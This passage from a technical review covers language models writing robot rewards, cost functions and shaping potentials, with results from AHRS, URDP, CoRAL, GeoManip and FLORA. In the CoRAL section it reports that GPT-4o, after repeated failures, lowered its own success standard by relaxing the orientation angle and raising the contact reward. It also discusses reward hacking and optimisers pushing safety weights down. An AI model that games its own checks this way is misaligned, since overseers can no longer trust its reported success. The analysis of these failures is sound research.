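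The language model leaves z_min blank. Software sets it from 50 ten-second recordings of an expert controller in each speed range, choosing a height that the expert rarely went below. It also discards any formula that the experts violated more than half the time. This removes unrealistic proposals, but it can't add a requirement that the model left out.

The robot was supposed to change gait with speed: a walking trot up to 0.7 meters per second, a trot up to 1.7, and a bound above that. Atasever and colleagues compared the generated formulas with formulas written by people and with reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote in the style of Text2Reward. They ran each policy 20 times at each of nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 meters per second:

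| Source of the reward | Speeds at which the robot stayed within 15% of the command | Speeds at which it used the intended gait |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written formulas | All nine | All nine |
| GPT-5.5 formulas | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 1.3, and partly at 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 formulas | All nine | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 reward code | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

At 1.9 meters per second and above, every run with the reward code ended early, while the robot trained on Qwen's formulas completed every run. But the formulas were not better overall. When the prompt prescribed no gait, Qwen's formulas failed at 1.6 meters per second and above. GPT-5.5's formulas and its reward code both worked at all nine speeds under that prompt, and the code used less energy at six of them.

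Both GPT-5.5 policies in that test used a bound-like gait at every speed. At 0.3 meters per second, the robot took rapid steps and bobbed up and down, yet it scored 100% because the measure of success was average speed.

The results also provide little evidence about the value of the "temporal" part. Qwen got its perfect speed score with H = 1, when each formula covers only two steps, 0.02 seconds apart. With H = 30, or 0.6 seconds, its success rate fell to 28%. Atasever and colleagues suggest that a long window makes learning harder because the worst moment in it sets the reward, so a stumble keeps lowering the reward after the robot has recovered.

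The robot can violate the formulas because they enter the reward as a weighted sum of three groups (safety, speed and gait), so a gain in speed can outweigh a loss in safety. The units also affect how much each formula counts. A torso 2 centimeters too low has a robustness of −0.02, while a motor 2 newton-meters over its limit of 18 has a robustness of −2, so the motor counts far more unless the software rescales them first. Atasever and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

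### A separate search for the weights

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes URDP, a system that sets reward weights without expert recordings. A language model writes the reward terms, and Bayesian optimization finds their weights. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which values to test next, so it needs fewer training runs than trying values at random.

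URDP also saves training runs by comparing the generated programs beforehand. It skips programs whose terms duplicate those of another program. It gives a term a high uncertainty score if few of the programs contain it, and spends more of the search on programs with such terms. Many of these rare terms were missing from the human-written rewards, and removing them made the trained robots perform worse.

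Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 simulated tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. They report that it needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward. That figure comes from adding up the averages of three benchmarks of different sizes. Counting every task equally gives about 61%. With equal numbers of training runs, URDP also found better rewards:

| Benchmark | URDP | Eureka | Text2Reward | Human-written reward |
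|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Isaac Gym tasks (human reward = 1) | 3.42 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 20 two-handed tasks, success rate | 68% | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| 6 ManiSkill2 tasks, success rate | 79% | 45% | 55% | 43% |

The separate search seems to be a large part of the reason. When the researchers let the language model choose the weights instead, performance fell. They also looked at cases where Eureka's rewards got worse during its search on Isaac Gym. In 75% of them, the model had changed only the numbers, and on one task it kept switching among the same few settings. This agrees with the AHRS experiment, where GPT-4o was better at choosing formulas than weights.

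URDP still scores rewards by the benchmark's measure of success, so it can select against safety terms, as Eureka's search can. If a safety penalty lowers the fitness score, Bayesian optimization will lower its weight toward the smallest value allowed. Engineers could prevent this by setting a minimum weight, but they would have to choose it for terms they did not write.

### Cost code for a planner

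In CoRAL, Cicek and colleagues pair free-form code with a planner instead of RL. GPT-4o writes the code, a cost function in Python. At each update, the planner simulates 256 variations of its plan, each 32 steps long, so it runs the cost function 8,192 times. Engineers choose the planner in advance, along with the largest movement it may command and a fast low-level controller that lets the arm yield on contact.

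One task is to pick up a cutting board that lies flat on a table. The robot has to push the board until its handle sticks out over the edge, then grasp the handle. GPT-4o's code blends these two stages with a number r between 0 and 1, which rises as the handle comes out and the board settles. Its main terms include:

cost = 12(1 − r) · (distance to the pushing point) + 20r · (distance to the handle) − 32r · (height lifted)

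The robot does best by pushing when r is near 0 and by grasping and lifting when r is near 1. The gradual change avoids a jump in cost between stages.

The code may have a flaw, because r depends on the board being still and lifting also moves the board. At a lifting speed of 0.3 meters per second, the code's measure of stillness drops from 1 to 0.41. In the middle of the lift, this could shift the cost back toward pushing.

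Cicek and colleagues compared CoRAL with an L2R baseline and with two cost functions that human experts wrote for each task, one with a single stage and one with several. The table gives successes in ten simulated attempts:

| Task | CoRAL | CoRAL without revision | L2R baseline | Expert, single stage | Expert, several stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cutting board, then pick it up | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
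| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place in clutter | 10 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with a constant force | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Some tasks need conditions in MPC as well. In the two expert columns, which use the same planner, adding stages raised success from 0 to 8 on the cutting board and from 3 to 9 on the wall flip, and made little difference on the other tasks. The RL comparisons of templates and code could not provide this evidence.

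Most of CoRAL's advantage came from revising its cost function and its estimates of weight and friction after failures. Free-form code was not enough to make it work well, since without revision it succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts, fewer than the L2R baseline's 29. CoRAL also reuses plans that worked before and suggests where the robot should touch an object. In one comparison on the wall flip, suggested contact points cut the number of control steps from 199 to 32.

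On a real arm, CoRAL succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts. In the plotted trial of the constant-force task, it kept the force near its target of about 5 newtons. A language model can therefore write a useful cost term for contact force, though not a hard limit, when the robot has force sensors.

In one of two recurring mistakes, GPT-4o made one weight 1,000 times as large as another, so the planner effectively ignored the smaller term. In response, the researchers asked the model to keep weights within a typical range of 0.1 to 10. Nothing enforces this range, and their published cost function for the cutting board has weights from 0.001 to 32.

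The model also wrote incomplete conditions for changing stages. For example, the robot might start to grasp as soon as the board's edge passed the edge of the table, before enough of the handle stuck out. Such errors occurred in fewer than 10% of trials.

A language model that can revise the reward it wrote can lower the standard for success as well as improve the method. After repeated failures to flip a box against the wall, GPT-4o increased the reward for contact with the wall and relaxed the angle at which the box earned its orientation reward. A fixed test of success would reveal a lowered standard.

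### Geometric constraints in words and code

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GeoManip*, put a readable step between the request and the code. GPT-4o divides a task into stages and lists the geometric constraints for each. To line up a knife for cutting a carrot, it lists three:

- The blade's direction is perpendicular to the carrot's axis.
- The plane of the blade is perpendicular to the table.
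- The center of the knife is 10 centimeters above the center of the carrot.

GPT-4o then writes a function for each constraint. The function receives points on the surfaces of the relevant parts, which a vision system has located, and must return zero if the constraint is met and a positive number otherwise. Each function works much like a cost term in L2R's template, except that the language model writes it for the task.

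A fixed solver finds the position and rotation of the gripper that minimize

(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)/K + 0.02 · (distance moved) + 0.075 · (angle turned)

where f₁ to f_K are the generated functions. The solver then works out the path, using a separate set of constraints that apply along the way. It looks for good positions rather than a high total over time, so the robot cannot gain anything by circling or delaying.

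These constraints are costs, not hard limits. Suppose the knife starts parallel to the carrot and GPT-4o writes the first constraint as |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between them. Turning the knife by 90 degrees (1.571 radians) adds 0.118 to the movement cost and lowers the average constraint cost by 1/K, where K is the number of constraints. With three constraints, the average falls by 0.333, so the turn lowers the total. With nine, it falls by only 0.111, so the solver leaves the knife parallel. GPT-4o never sets a weight, but it changes the balance between movement and the constraints by adding constraints or by choosing the scale of each function.

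The required form makes some mistakes easier to find. A person who doesn't know Python can read the three sentences about the knife. Software could also place a virtual knife in the correct position and check that each function returns zero, then tilt the knife and check that the value rises. No similar test exists for an arbitrary reward program, because nobody knows in advance what value it should return.

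Neither check would reveal that a constraint is missing from the list. Tang and colleagues name missing constraints as one cause of failure. In one case, the robot gripped a banana in a bad place and the banana slipped. The user uploaded a video and asked for a correction, and GPT-4o added a constraint to grip near the center. The system also fails if the camera cannot see the relevant part of an object clearly.

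On a real arm, GeoManip succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at picking and placing objects, 7 at pouring, 6 at opening things and 4 at stirring. OpenVLA, a model that outputs actions directly, succeeded in 15% of attempts overall after training on 30 demonstrations per task. In simulation, GeoManip cut a carrot in two of five attempts, while ReKep, a similar system that relates points on objects instead of whole parts, did so in one of five. None of these experiments compared GeoManip with a reward template or free-form reward code.

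### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping restricts the form of the code in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Their answer starts with a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the bonus is

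F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. RL then trains on R + F, where R is the original, or base, reward.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the idea with a bicycle that must pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each step forward. One step forward and one step back now give a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth.

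Now suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back loses 3. Going forward and back therefore earns −2 in total, as it did before the designer added a bonus.

The same thing happens on any closed path. Without discounting, the bonuses along a path add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

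When the bonuses along a path are added up, every potential between the first and the last cancels, so the total is zero if the path ends where it began. The circling agent in the grid world would therefore gain nothing from a bonus of this form.

Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

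With discounting, a single loop can earn a little more or less than zero, but the guarantee still holds. Let Q(s, a) be the highest total reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this total to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environments, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

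The guarantee has conditions:

- The bonus must use the same discount factor as the training.
- Φ must depend only on the state, which can include a record of past events.
- If attempts end after a limited time, Φ must be zero in every final state.

The last condition is easy to miss in generated code. Suppose a robot carries a cup from a state with a potential of 0 to one with 0.8, then drops it, which ends the attempt. If the final state still has a potential of 0.8, the robot keeps a bonus of 0.8 despite failing. Setting the final potential to zero makes the last step subtract that bonus.

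Shaping does not give a planner the same guarantee. A planner stops its simulation before the task ends, so the bonuses add up to the potential of the last simulated state minus that of the current one. This sum amounts to the estimate of later costs that Howell and colleagues suggest adding at the end of the horizon. It may help a planner with a short horizon, but it can also change which plan scores best.

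### Potentials that models write or learn

Engineers can have a language model write Φ and fixed software calculate F. Φ can contain any conditions or formulas, and a mistake in it will not change which policy is best. The mistake can still slow training, perhaps so much that the robot never finds that policy. Klassen notes that an ideal potential equals the highest total reward still available from each state, which is hard to estimate for a new task.

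Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn the potential from images. A small vision language model compares pairs of images from the robot's training and judges which is closer to the goal. A neural network turns these judgments into a potential between 0 and 0.9, with zero for final states. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the last step still earns at least 0.1 after shaping subtracts the previous state's potential.

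The guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, so the potential can keep changing as new judgments arrive. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning in two simulated environments, even though the small model makes mistakes. If the learned scores served directly as the reward, the robot could learn the wrong behavior from those mistakes.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine shaping with a separate parameter search. In their system, FLORA, a language model writes the potential Φ as a program that uses the tracked positions of the gripper and objects. Bayesian optimization then adjusts the program's thresholds and weights to fit recorded demonstrations, so that Φ rises as the task progresses. This step works with five demonstrations and requires no trial and error on the robot.

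After 20 minutes of RL, a real robot arm trained with FLORA opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. One trained with only a success-or-failure signal had no successes on either task by then. After an hour, the arm trained with FLORA unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, and neither of the other methods tested had succeeded.

The cancellation that protects against loops also causes a problem that Xu and colleagues call potential collapse. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends up with almost the same total bonus as one that never touched it. FLORA therefore adds a bonus for the highest milestone the robot has reached, and the robot keeps this bonus even if it later loses progress. FLORA includes the highest milestone in the state, so the bonus still has the required form.

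The proof assumes that a task continues indefinitely. If an attempt ends and the robot keeps its milestone bonus, the final potential is not zero and the guarantee may fail. A robot could then prefer reliable partial progress to a riskier attempt at finishing.

### Why shaping cannot repair a wrong base reward

Xu and colleagues say their design eliminates reward hacking by construction. At most, this is true of hacking caused by the shaping bonus. The guarantee preserves the best policy under the base reward, even when that policy is bad. In Google DeepMind's Lego task, the robot earned the base reward by turning the block over, and no potential function would have made that a worse choice. Similarly, if a camera system mistakes a half-open box for an open one, a shaped reward can help the robot learn to leave the box half open.

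Many safety terms also don't belong in shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that an ordinary reward depends on the robot's current state, while a potential-based one rewards improvement. Suppose engineers lower the potential by 5 whenever a care robot presses too hard on a patient's arm. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 when it starts to press and gets 5 back when it stops, so the two cancel out however long it presses. A penalty for every second of excessive force would discourage pressing too hard. That penalty changes which policy is best, as it should, so it belongs in the base reward.
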